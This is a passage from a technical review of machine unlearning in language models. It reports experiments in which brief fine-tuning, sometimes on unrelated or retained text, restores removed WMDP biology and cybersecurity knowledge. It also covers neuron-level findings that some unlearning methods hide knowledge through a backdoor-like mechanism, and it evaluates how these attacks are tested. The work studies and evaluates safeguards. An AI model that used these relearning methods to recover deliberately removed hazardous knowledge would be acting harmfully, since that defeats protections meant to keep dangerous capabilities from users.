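| Method and vector | Biology: unlearned | After 5 biology texts | After 5 cyber texts | Cyber: unlearned | After 5 biology texts | After 5 cyber texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
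| RAd, random | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 42.3% |
| RAd, truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 34.3% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| RAd, sentiment | 26.5% | 29.1% | 27.6% | 25.7% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| RAd, refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 28.1% | 27.2% | 26.5% | 27.5% |
| RAb, truthfulness | 39.8% | 63.8% | 63.0% | 28.9% | 38.6% | 40.6% |
| RAb, sentiment | 38.8% | 58.1% | 53.2% | 33.1% | 40.5% | 39.8% |
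| RAb, refusal | 48.3% | 61.5% | 61.6% | 25.6% | 34.7% | 37.7% |

With the random vector, which makes RAd most like RMU, five cybersecurity texts restored 84% of the lost accuracy on biology, compared with 87% for five biology texts. Scientific articles and pages of computer code have little in common in subject or wording, but unlearning had pushed the activations for both fields towards the same vector. Undoing that change for one field probably undid much of it for the other.

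The effect isn't symmetrical. Five biology texts restored only 46% of the lost accuracy on cybersecurity, while cybersecurity texts restored 94%, so the subject still made a difference. Models unlearned using RAd with a truthfulness or sentiment vector resisted fine-tuning on five texts of either kind. The fine-tuning may have harmed the truthfulness model, whose general knowledge score fell from 54.9% to 47.4% after the biology texts. Dang and colleagues consider their models vulnerable whatever the vector, because other attacks on the weights restored most of the knowledge.

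### How far the findings agree

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different unlearning methods. Yoon and colleagues attacked methods that make particular sequences of words less likely, so it makes sense that similar sequences help relearning most. Dang and colleagues attacked methods that shift the model's activations in one common direction, so any text that reverses the shift can bring back several subjects at once. The mathematics experiment fits this division, since the RMU model regained about twice the share of its lost accuracy that the NPO model did.

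It is harder to explain why fine-tuning on mathematics restored biology knowledge after RMU, while fine-tuning on WikiText didn't restore forgotten knowledge after similar unlearning methods. One possible reason is that WikiText was the retain set, so fine-tuning on it may have had little to correct. But image classifiers did recover after fine-tuning on retained images. The mathematics and WikiText experiments also used different base models.

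How much a model appears to relearn also depends on the format of the test. Hu and colleagues restored a model's memorized passages of a novel by fine-tuning it on a general description of Harry Potter and his friends. In the later experiment, apparently the same description had little effect on trivia questions. Training on continuous prose seems to help a model continue prose, but not answer questions. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that relearning needs fewer examples when they have the same format as the unlearning text.

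Yet the relearning text doesn't have to match the forgotten text. Deeb and Roger unlearned plain sentences and relearned with multiple-choice questions, and most of the knowledge from pretraining still returned. This happened even with gradient difference, which works on word probabilities, so the division by method doesn't explain every result. But their relearn set matched the format of the test, as the form set did in the TOFU experiment.

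Their result with invented birthdays is the hardest to reconcile with the case for sentence form. After gradient difference, relearning some people's birth years brought back almost none of the others', even though the test used the same sentence form. Almost exactly the same design brought back 70% or more of TOFU's names after gradient ascent. The unlearning may simply have been more thorough for the birthdays. An experimenter could check by giving that unlearned model the start of a sentence about someone's birth and seeing whether it fills in the year.

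## Why does the forgotten knowledge return?

Forgotten knowledge returns mainly because unlearning leaves much of it in the weights, and further training can make the model use it again. Experiments with lists of names, image classifiers and the neurons of language models each show part of how this happens. Researchers still disagree about which property of an unlearned model determines how much comes back.

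### One name brings back another

Hu and colleagues start from the way unlearning methods treat a text. Gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods minimize an average over the tokens of each forgotten text $x$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=2}^{|x|}\ell(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

Lowering this loss makes each token $x_i$ less likely given the preceding tokens $x_{<i}$. Hu and colleagues argue that associations between different parts of the text can survive this training, so a model that relearns the beginning may then recover the rest.

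They tested the idea with the names "Anthony" and "Mark". They took the lists of names that the model had unlearned, cut each one off at "Anthony" and fine-tuned the model on what was left, so none of the relearning text contained "Mark". They also varied how often the pair had appeared in the original lists, and saved each model after 7, 12 and 17 steps of relearning. The table shows how often the models produced the pair when given 100 shuffled lists ending in "Anthony".

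| Relearning | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The more often the model had seen the two names together, the less relearning it needed. The results for a single appearance are also a rough control for the model writing "Mark" by chance. With zero cases in 100, a chance rate above about 3% is unlikely, so chance can't explain the high figures for five and seven appearances.

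Hu and colleagues also tracked the loss on each name, and both losses rose during unlearning. During relearning, the loss on "Mark" fell along with the loss on "Anthony", although the model was never trained on "Mark". They measured the loss on "Mark" with "Anthony" already in the text, so unlearning had weakened the link between the names and relearning had strengthened it again. With the forgotten TOFU names, by contrast, unlearning had suppressed the opening phrase but left most of the names after it intact.

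When the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared more often in the experiment, the model also saw "Mark" more often, so familiarity with that name could account for some of the effect. An experimenter could check this by keeping the total count of "Mark" fixed and varying only how many times it follows "Anthony".

### How training on one text changes another

A short calculation shows how the loss on a name can fall without any training on it. Write $L_T$ for the loss on the target set, $L_R$ for the loss on the relearn set, and $g_T$ and $g_R$ for the gradients of these losses at the current weights $\theta$. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta-\eta g_R$. If the step is small, the target loss changes by roughly its gradient times the movement:

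$$L_T(\theta-\eta g_R)-L_T(\theta)\approx-\eta\,(g_T\cdot g_R).$$

The dot product $g_T\cdot g_R$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_T=(3,4)$ and $\eta=0.01$. If the relearn set has the gradient $g_R=(4,3)$, the dot product is $12+12=24$, and the target loss falls by 0.24. If $g_R=(4,-3)$, the dot product is $12-12=0$, and the target loss does not change. Both versions of $g_R$ have length 5, so the two steps move the weights equally far and differ only in direction. With $g_R=(-4,-3)$, the target loss would rise by 0.24, and fine-tuning would deepen the forgetting.

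So a relearn set that shares no sentences with the target set can still help if its gradient points in a similar direction. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' measurements on TOFU, where the questions about other authors' names had gradients much closer to those of the target questions than the less effective relearn set did. The formula holds for one small step. A whole fine-tuning run adds up many such steps, and both gradients change as the weights change.

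Aligned gradients can't supply a specific name, however. Suppose relearning teaches a model only that a common male name comes next, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 such names. Its loss on "Mark" is then $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If the loss was 9 after unlearning, it has fallen by almost half without any memory of the pair. But the loss on "Paul" is now 4.6 too. To answer "Mark" with a probability of 90%, the model needs a loss of about 0.1 on "Mark", which requires information that favours "Mark" over the other 99 names. If the relearn set doesn't contain this information, it must come from the weights.

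The criterion for removal from earlier in this report makes the argument exact. Fine-tuning computes the relearned weights $\theta'$ from the unlearned weights $\theta_u$, the relearn set and some random choices that have nothing to do with the answer $Y$. By a standard result called the data-processing inequality,

$$I(\theta';Y)\le I(\theta_u,D_{\text{relearn}};Y).$$

If the unlearned weights and the relearn set together contain no information about the name, the relearned model has none either.

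A model without the information can still learn it quickly from someone who has the answers. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs examples in which the data was left out of training entirely and a single step of fine-tuning still recovers it. The paper also shows that the speed of recovery can vary while the amount of information stays the same.

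One reason is that networks with different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to the same training. Consider a network with two weights whose output is $w_1w_2x$. With an input of 1, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ both give an output of 1. But a small gradient step changes the output in proportion to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the same training changes the second network's output about 50 times as much. Fast relearning is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge survived unlearning than the return of facts that were not in the relearn set.

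### Distance from the base model

If the knowledge is still in the weights, some measurable property of those weights might predict how easily it returns. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for such a property in small image classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain without the forget set. One forget set was 10% of the airplane images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled images. They chose unusual images because a classifier recognises a typical airplane whether or not it trained on that image. With typical images, the unlearning methods behaved much like retraining.

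After training on retained images, the unlearned models recovered to nearly 100% accuracy on the unusual images, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. The unlearned models must have kept something from the forgotten images, because the retrained model had seen the same retained airplanes and didn't get better at recognising unusual ones.

Siddiqui and colleagues found two properties that predict resistance to relearning. One is the distance between the base model and the unlearned model, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights:

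$$\lVert\theta_{\text{unlearn}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\rVert_2.$$

The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the weights that lie on a straight line between the two models:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearn}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

If the loss stays low from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$, no barrier separates the models. Unlearned models that resisted relearning better were farther from the base model.

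The forgotten knowledge may return because the base model already fits the retained images very well. Training the unlearned model on those images can therefore move its weights back to or near the base model's, which also restores its knowledge of the forgotten images. This is more likely if the unlearned model starts close to the base model, with no loss barrier between them.

To make relearning harder, Siddiqui and colleagues added terms to the unlearning objective that push the weights away from the base model while the classifier keeps its accuracy on other images. Their methods resisted relearning significantly better than SCRUB, which changes a model's outputs, and Circuit Breakers, which changes its internal representations. TAR, a method designed to protect language models against fine-tuning, added no resistance beyond that of the unlearning it started from. Increasing the distance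 from the base model raised the resistance, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between the two. But the experiments used small classifiers and forget sets of individual images, so the result may not hold for facts in a language model.

### Which weights move

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue that the distance unlearning moves a language model's weights can be an unreliable sign of how well the model resists relearning. Adding random noise to every weight moves a model a long way and ruins it, but it then appears robust because it can't answer anything. They propose that resistance depends on which weights the unlearning changes.

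Their measure is called the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG). The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the signal that arrives through input channel $j$ of a layer. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the strength of that signal on forget-set text and on retain-set text. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the importance of the weight for each kind of text is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}.$$

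A weight of 2 whose channel has strength 6 on forget text and 3 on retain text has $F=4$ and $R=1$, so it matters more for the forgotten material. With $D$ for the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the measure is

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

The cosine is 1 if the size of each weight's change is exactly proportional to its importance, and 0 if the changes and the important weights don't overlap. A high FRAG therefore means unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forget set and spared those that matter for the rest.

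This should help because, in such a layer, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ contains the strength of channel $j$ as a factor. If the channel is inactive on the relearn text, the gradient is zero and fine-tuning can't undo the change to that weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument covers only small steps. The argument is also weaker if the attacker has some forget-set text, which makes those channels active again.

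They built an unlearning method on the same idea, called Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP). It involves no training. In each row of a weight matrix, FRP ranks the weights by

$$S_{ij}=\operatorname{rank}(F_{ij})-\beta\operatorname{rank}(R_{ij})+\lambda\operatorname{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

and sets a fixed share of the highest-ranking ones to zero. The last term favours large weights, since removing a tiny weight changes little. A higher $\beta$ protects the model's other knowledge more strongly.

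The table shows their results on TOFU for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, averaged over forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors. The last four columns give extraction strength, which Choi and colleagues also used to score memorized answers. Lower values mean the model reproduces less of the forgotten material. Utility combines scores on what the model should still know. Selective pruning is an older method that removes whole neurons.

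| Method | Distance | FRAG | Utility | Unlearned | After retain text | After forget text | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | – | – | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.498 | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
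| RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.237 |
| FRP, $\beta=0$ | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
| FRP, $\beta=0.15$ | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |

Training on text about only the authors the model was meant to keep (the retain-text column) raised the RMU model's score from 0.105 to 0.412 but left the retrained reference at 0.063, so the gain must have come from the unlearned weights. Training on retained material therefore restores forgotten answers in language models as well as in image classifiers.

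After gradient ascent, fine-tuning on text about the retained authors unexpectedly restored more of the forgotten answers than fine-tuning on the forget set did, 0.284 against 0.153. Gradient ascent had badly damaged the model, reducing its utility to 0.199. Fine-tuning on the retain text raised utility to 0.598, while the forget text raised it to only 0.359. The model apparently had to regain its general ability to write answers before it could produce the forgotten ones. A similar effect may help explain why fine-tuning on both texts together restored the most forgotten answers for every unlearning method.

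The distances support the criticism. NPO and RMU moved the weights about equally far, yet the RMU model ended at 0.742 and the NPO model at 0.331. Selective pruning moved the weights farther than FRP, yet the model it produced recovered more. Across 30 unlearned models that hadn't collapsed, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect prediction. The correlation between FRAG and recovery was −0.78. When Chen and colleagues left out the models made with their own method, the correlation for FRAG was still −0.74, while the correlation for distance weakened to −0.10.

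FRAG separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change all of them, but it does little to distinguish among the latter, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In the table, RMU has the highest FRAG of the four methods that train all the weights. It also recovers the most, although a higher FRAG should predict less recovery. The printed FRAG values also can't be the formula's raw output. $F$, $R$ and $D$ have no negative entries, so the difference between the two cosines can't exceed 1.

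FRP resists relearning best of the methods in the table, but it somewhat reduces general ability. The fairest comparison is between methods with a utility of about 0.49. After fine-tuning on both texts, FRP with the higher $\beta$ scored 0.201, against 0.331 for NPO and 0.237 for selective pruning. Selective pruning, the older method, had therefore already achieved most of FRP's improvement over NPO. FRP's score was nearly three times the reference's 0.071, so a good deal of the forgotten material had survived.

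FRP's lead over selective pruning was much wider on a larger model with 3 billion parameters. But when the attacker had only retain text, NPO did better on this model than the utility-preserving version of FRP. NPO ended at 0.108 and that version of FRP at 0.127, with utilities before the attack of 0.663 and 0.555.

Chen and colleagues also tried FRP on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to 42.9% and didn't rise after fine-tuning on retain text, whereas an RMU model regained 70% of the accuracy it had lost. But 42.9% is still far above guessing, and the FRP model's MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

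These results don't refute the work on image classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues increased the distance while training the classifier to stay accurate, whereas adding random noise does nothing to preserve accuracy. The findings could both hold if increasing the distance helps only when it preserves what the model should keep, but nobody has tested the two measures side by side in both settings.

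### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) examine a model's activations instead of its weights. They call forgetting reversible if relearning restores nearly all the accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also destroys accuracy on the retained material. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

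Their main summary measure is the mean PCA distance. For each layer, they find the two directions in which the base model's activations vary most and measure how far the activations have shifted within that plane. They then average these shifts over all layers. A small distance means the model represents the text much as it did before, even if its answers have changed.

Xu and colleagues applied 100 consecutive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, for scientific abstracts and computer code. They used gradient ascent at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, then fine-tuned the model on all of the forgotten texts. The base model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

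| Learning rate for unlearning | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | PCA distance on forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| Middle | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| Highest | 0% → 2.1% | 0% → 1.8% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

After unlearning, all three models seemed to have lost almost all of the targeted knowledge, but only the one with the large PCA distance stayed that way after relearning. Because the distance was already large before relearning, it could be used to predict the outcome, while the accuracy scores could not. The prediction is coarse, because the ranges for the lowest and middle learning rates overlap almost completely across four runs.

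The relearn set contained the texts on which Xu and colleagues tested the model, so the forget-set figures don't measure benign relearning. Both recovered models in the table scored higher than the base model, and another unlearned model reached 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may strengthen features that relearning can then use. A simpler explanation is the extra training on the forget set, which could be tested by applying the same fine-tuning to a reference model retrained without that set.

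Retain-set accuracy is more informative because it rose from 6.2% to 65.0% at the middle learning rate, although the relearn set contained no retain-set texts. The model must have kept most of its ability to predict those texts, even though it seemed to have lost it. Much of that ability is probably general skill with abstracts and code, so the result is weaker evidence about individual facts.

Xu and colleagues also report scores for a membership-inference attack, which uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. A score of 50% is chance. For the ruined model in the last row, the score rose from 26% after unlearning to 75% after relearning, above the base model's 71%, even though the model could predict almost nothing. A rebound in this score is therefore not evidence that knowledge has returned.

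One method, which combines gradient difference with WAGLE, came closer to the ideal. WAGLE selects influential weights and changes only those. Unlearning reduced forget-set accuracy to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on part of the retain set raised it to only 46.9%, recovering 22% of the lost accuracy. After stronger unlearning, fine-tuning on unrelated text recovered only 7%. In these two tests, unlearning had also lowered accuracy on the retained material by 10 and 14 points. The success of a method that changes only selected weights fits Chen and colleagues' account. But Xu and colleagues call this forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible. In their main experiments, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set restored performance, whereas the tests of the WAGLE method used no forget-set text.

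One explanation for reversible forgetting is that a small change in the last layers can alter the output probabilities dramatically while the earlier layers keep working as before. If unlearning makes large changes in many layers, the changes compound and the original representations don't come back.

### Looking inside the unlearned models

Some evidence of surviving knowledge doesn't depend on fine-tuning. In *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) found that different questions and strategic prompts could reveal gaps in forgetting that standard tests had missed.

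Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. It examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge. The study tested 23 models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions, according to Infobae's news report *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

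In the usual version of this test, where the model chooses a letter, the models seemed to have forgotten. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. A model can give an answer a very low probability and still rank it above every alternative. Relearning needs this remaining ranking to bring back a particular name or fact.

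They then looked for the cause in individual neurons. Each neuron in these models computes a number from the text, called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. The unlearning methods with the best scores on the standard test worked like a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that certain inputs trigger. Infobae reports that some neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weakly active on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted the model's calculation of the answer.

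The design of WMDP may encourage unlearning methods that disrupt a model's answers whenever the subject comes up, instead of erasing individual facts, because its questions cover facts that the unlearning texts may not contain. Erasing only the facts in those texts wouldn't lower the score on questions about other facts, but disrupting answers on the whole subject would. This would also explain how fine-tuning on a handful of examples can restore hundreds of answers, since it only has to turn off the disruption.

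Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO or TAR seemed instead to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end, much as Xu and colleagues' explanation would predict. The damage extended to other kinds of text. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), adds that these methods amplified neurons that are normally active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50 for most methods and by several hundred for TAR.

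Two interventions support the claim that the answers were still there. In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap reset a small group of altered neurons to their state before unlearning, and answers that the unlearning had pushed down returned to first place. Resetting randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. 凤凰网 reports that the group numbered a few dozen out of about 460,000, which is far too few to hold all the recovered facts. The other intervention reversed an effect of two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, which had shifted the internal signals on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of right answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

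Similarly, Dang and colleagues found that a few cybersecurity texts can restore biology knowledge when unlearning has pushed both subjects towards the same random vector. In each case, one change had suppressed many facts, so reversing it restored many of them.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reproduces a similar effect in a small artificial network, where the cause is easier to see. Many networks pass a score through a threshold that turns every negative value into zero. Suppose a network gives two inputs the scores 3 and 1, and training then lowers both by 5. The scores become −2 and −4, so the network outputs zero for both inputs. The scores still differ, though, and adding 5 back restores the original outputs. In the paper's experiment, undoing one such shift partly exposed the suppressed feature. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish that the same process occurs in language models.

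Resetting neurons this way requires the original model, so it is useful for diagnosis but not much use to an attacker. The ranking test also lacks a control. A model with general knowledge of computing but none of the hazardous material would rank some correct answers first, and nobody knows how many. In the nine models that didn't reach the threshold, the facts may be gone, or the unlearning may have disturbed the probabilities so much that they no longer reflect the facts the model still contains.

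## Does a low recovery figure show that the knowledge is gone?

A low recovery figure doesn't by itself show that the knowledge is gone. Unlearning may have removed it, but the fine-tuning may also have been too brief or of the wrong kind, or unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer questions about anything. Successful recovery is easier to interpret, because if a relearned model gives a hard-to-guess fact that the relearn set leaves out, the fact must already have been in its weights.

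The value of a failed attempt depends on how often the test would succeed if the knowledge were still there. Call that probability $s$, and let $p$ be the probability of removal as judged before the test. If a model without the knowledge always gets a low score, then

$$P(\text{removed}\mid\text{low score})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-s)}.$$

Suppose the knowledge is equally likely to be gone or still present. If a test that detects surviving knowledge nine times in ten finds nothing, the probability that the knowledge is gone rises to 91%. If the test detects it only two times in ten, the same result raises the probability to only 56%, which is weak evidence of removal.

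Some common tests are too weak to recover knowledge that a model still has. Xu and colleagues tried jailbreak prompts, five examples from the forget set in the prompt, and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) on models whose overall performance had collapsed. None of these restored the forgotten answers, but fine-tuning did. An experimenter who had tried only prompts might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

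### Telling targeted change from general damage

A model that answers every question at random gets about the lowest recovery figure possible. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Danial Ataee and Peter Triantafillou of the University of Warwick look for this kind of damage inside the model. For a set of texts $C$, they measure how sensitive the loss $L$ is to each weight $\theta_i$, using the average squared gradient:

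$$F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

They then compare the whole list of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

$$\text{shift}(C)=\frac{\lVert F(C;\theta_{\text{base}})-F(C;\theta_{\text{unlearn}})\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta_{\text{base}})\rVert}\times 100\%.$$

If a model had two weights with sensitivities 3 and 4, and unlearning raised the second sensitivity to 4.5, the shift would be $0.5/5$, or 10%.

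They calculate the shift on three kinds of text: the forget set, neighbouring text from the same field that the model should keep, and WikiText. The three shifts place each unlearned model in one of four classes, which they check in this order:

- No-op: all three shifts are below 1.5%.
- Globally destructive: the shift on WikiText is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two.
- Partially localized: the shift is larger on the forget set than on the neighbouring text.
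- Collateral dominant: the shift on the neighbouring text is at least as large as on the forget set.

The 0.75 threshold comes from a gap in the data. Among 65 unlearned models that had changed noticeably on WMDP, none had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85.

Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a large shift in a model's weights doesn't prove removal, because hiding a fact changes the weights too. A small shift can also be ambiguous. On TOFU, most methods barely changed the weights, which could mean that they failed or that removing facts about invented authors takes little change.

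The relearning test used 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned for the same amount of training on 50 documents from WMDP's forget set. The table shows the eight that unlearning had noticeably changed. WMDP accuracy is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores, which was 57.0% for the base model. General accuracy is the score on MMLU subjects outside the neighbouring fields, which was 65.7% for the base model. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and LoKU+FILA is a method built around LoRA.

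| Method | Shift: forget set | Shift: neighbouring | Shift: WikiText | WMDP accuracy | Share of the loss regained | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 29.4% → 56.8% | 99% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 26.3% → 56.5% | 98% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 40.2% → 56.2% | 95% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| SimNPO | 6.6% | 11.6% | 2.2% | 38.8% → 56.1% | 95% | 60.8% → 65.1% |
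| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% → 57.6% | 111% | 64.1% → 65.7% |
| LoKU+FILA | 14.2% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 23.5% → 24.6% | 3% | 25.3% → 25.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 25.6% → 25.6% | 0% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 25.6% → 25.8% | 0% | 24.0% → 25.7% |

RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy and Adaptive-RMU regained 30, while the models in the last three rows regained at most 1.2. After relearning, the RMU model answered over 800 more questions correctly. Fifty documents could hardly contain that many answers, so most of the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights.

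The last three methods in the table rank as the most robust by recovery alone, but their models score at or near chance on every subject. The gradient ascent and gradient difference models even got exactly the same number of questions right, 314 of 1,273 in biology and 528 of 1,987 in cybersecurity, which suggests that both models chose the same option almost every time.

This damage shows up as clearly in general accuracy scores as in the WikiText shifts. Across the four models that Ataee and Triantafillou studied, all 13 globally destructive results came with a large loss of general accuracy, which fell to chance in 11 of them. The shifts can also be imprecise. For gradient ascent, the margin of error is 16 percentage points, which is larger than the shift itself.

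Recovery can also be low because unlearning never removed the knowledge. Three further methods hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B or its WMDP score, and relearning added at most 0.6 points. On the larger Qwen3-32B, RMU left biology accuracy at 83.0%, slightly above the base model's 81.5%, and relearning raised the WMDP average by 0.1 points. In a table that lists only the points gained, an unchanged model, a badly damaged one and one that had lost the knowledge would look the same.

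### What eleven models can show

Across the 11 relearned models, those with a larger internal shift on the forget set tended to gain more accuracy (Spearman rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.03). A larger shift therefore didn't mean more lasting forgetting.

Eleven points are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from just above 0 to about 0.9. The points also aren't independent, because all 11 models have the same base and several of the methods are closely related, such as NPO and SimNPO.

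The correlation also depends on including both models that changed and models that didn't. Among the five methods that lowered the WMDP score without severely damaging the model, the rank correlation is −0.3. DPO had the largest shift of the five but the smallest gain, because it had removed little. All five models ended within a point of the base model's accuracy, so they regained almost the same share of the accuracy they had lost.

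Ataee and Triantafillou present the measurement as a way to choose which models to test further, and they don't claim that a large shift certifies removal.

### Broken models can recover too

Fine-tuning can partly restore a collapsed model. Gradient ascent had reduced Zephyr-7B to guessing, but the same fine-tuning raised its accuracy on WMDP by 0.17, about 55% of what it had lost. Its general accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.55, recovering 83% of the loss. The fine-tuning was therefore partly repairing general damage, so the gain on WMDP is a poor measure of how much knowledge of the forgotten subject had survived.

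Text about biosecurity and cybersecurity doesn't teach the other subjects on a broad exam, so most of the general knowledge must have been in Zephyr's weights while the model was scoring at chance. The Llama models that regained nothing could be in the same state and need more training, or a different kind. Fine-tuning a collapsed model on unrelated text first could test this. If its general accuracy returned but its accuracy on the forgotten subject didn't, even after further training on part of the forget set, the case that the knowledge was removed would be much stronger.

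The test's fine-tuning can also damage the model. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes this in a model that had unlearned passages from books through NPO and sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that looks for weights where small changes do little harm. When the experimenters fine-tuned the model on a small part of that text, its score on material it was supposed to keep fell from about 32.8 to 8.7 within 50 steps. They had expected the score to rise, and they suspect that unlearning had left the weights unstable. If they had measured general ability only before the fine-tuning, they could have mistaken a low recovery figure for resistance to relearning.

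Slight damage to the model seems to make forgotten knowledge easier to recover. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. Fine-tuning usually reversed the forgetting when unlearning had harmed performance on the retain set, but not when it hadn't. A rise of only 0.1% in retain-set loss could be enough to make the unlearning reversible. The paper attributes Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates to this, since they had allowed a drop of up to 5% on retained material.

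The two findings are compatible if recovery depends on how badly the model was damaged. A slightly damaged model still works, so fine-tuning can undo the damage and the forgetting together. A severely damaged model may regain nothing within a short test. But a single attack can't show that the undamaged models had lost the knowledge, and Deeb and Roger didn't vary how much damage they tolerated in a way that would test this explanation.

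A retrained reference shows how much an undamaged model without the knowledge would gain from the same fine-tuning. *UNO* (2025) makes this comparison with models that generate images of handwritten digits or celebrity faces. After fine-tuning on 20 examples of the forgotten class, all the unlearned digit models produced that class less often than the reference did, while all the unlearned face models produced it more often. Each result comes from one run and 128 images. The face models had evidently retained some knowledge of the class. The digit result isn't clear proof of removal, because a model that had only lost the class should relearn it about as easily as the reference. A model that learns it more slowly may be damaged or still suppressing the class.

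### Four options or a written answer

Changing the test format can reverse the conclusion about the same model. Hu and colleagues took a Zephyr model that had been unlearned with RMU and tested it on WMDP's multiple-choice questions and on written answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. They tried two ways of relearning, both with the same general background text. The first was ordinary fine-tuning, and the second also used knowledge of which part of the network RMU had altered.

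| | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| After the second procedure | 40.3% | 4.84 |

Ordinary fine-tuning restored 83% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions but only 9% on written answers. The second procedure restored 45% and 73%, respectively. An experimenter who used only ordinary fine-tuning would have concluded that RMU resists relearning if they tested with written answers, and that it doesn't if they tested with multiple-choice questions.

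The difference is probably because a written answer needs dozens of sensible tokens in a row, and the noise that RMU adds can disrupt any of them. The model's failure to write an answer was therefore weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed. The results of the second procedure support this, although part of the rise to 4.84 comes from the model writing readable English again.

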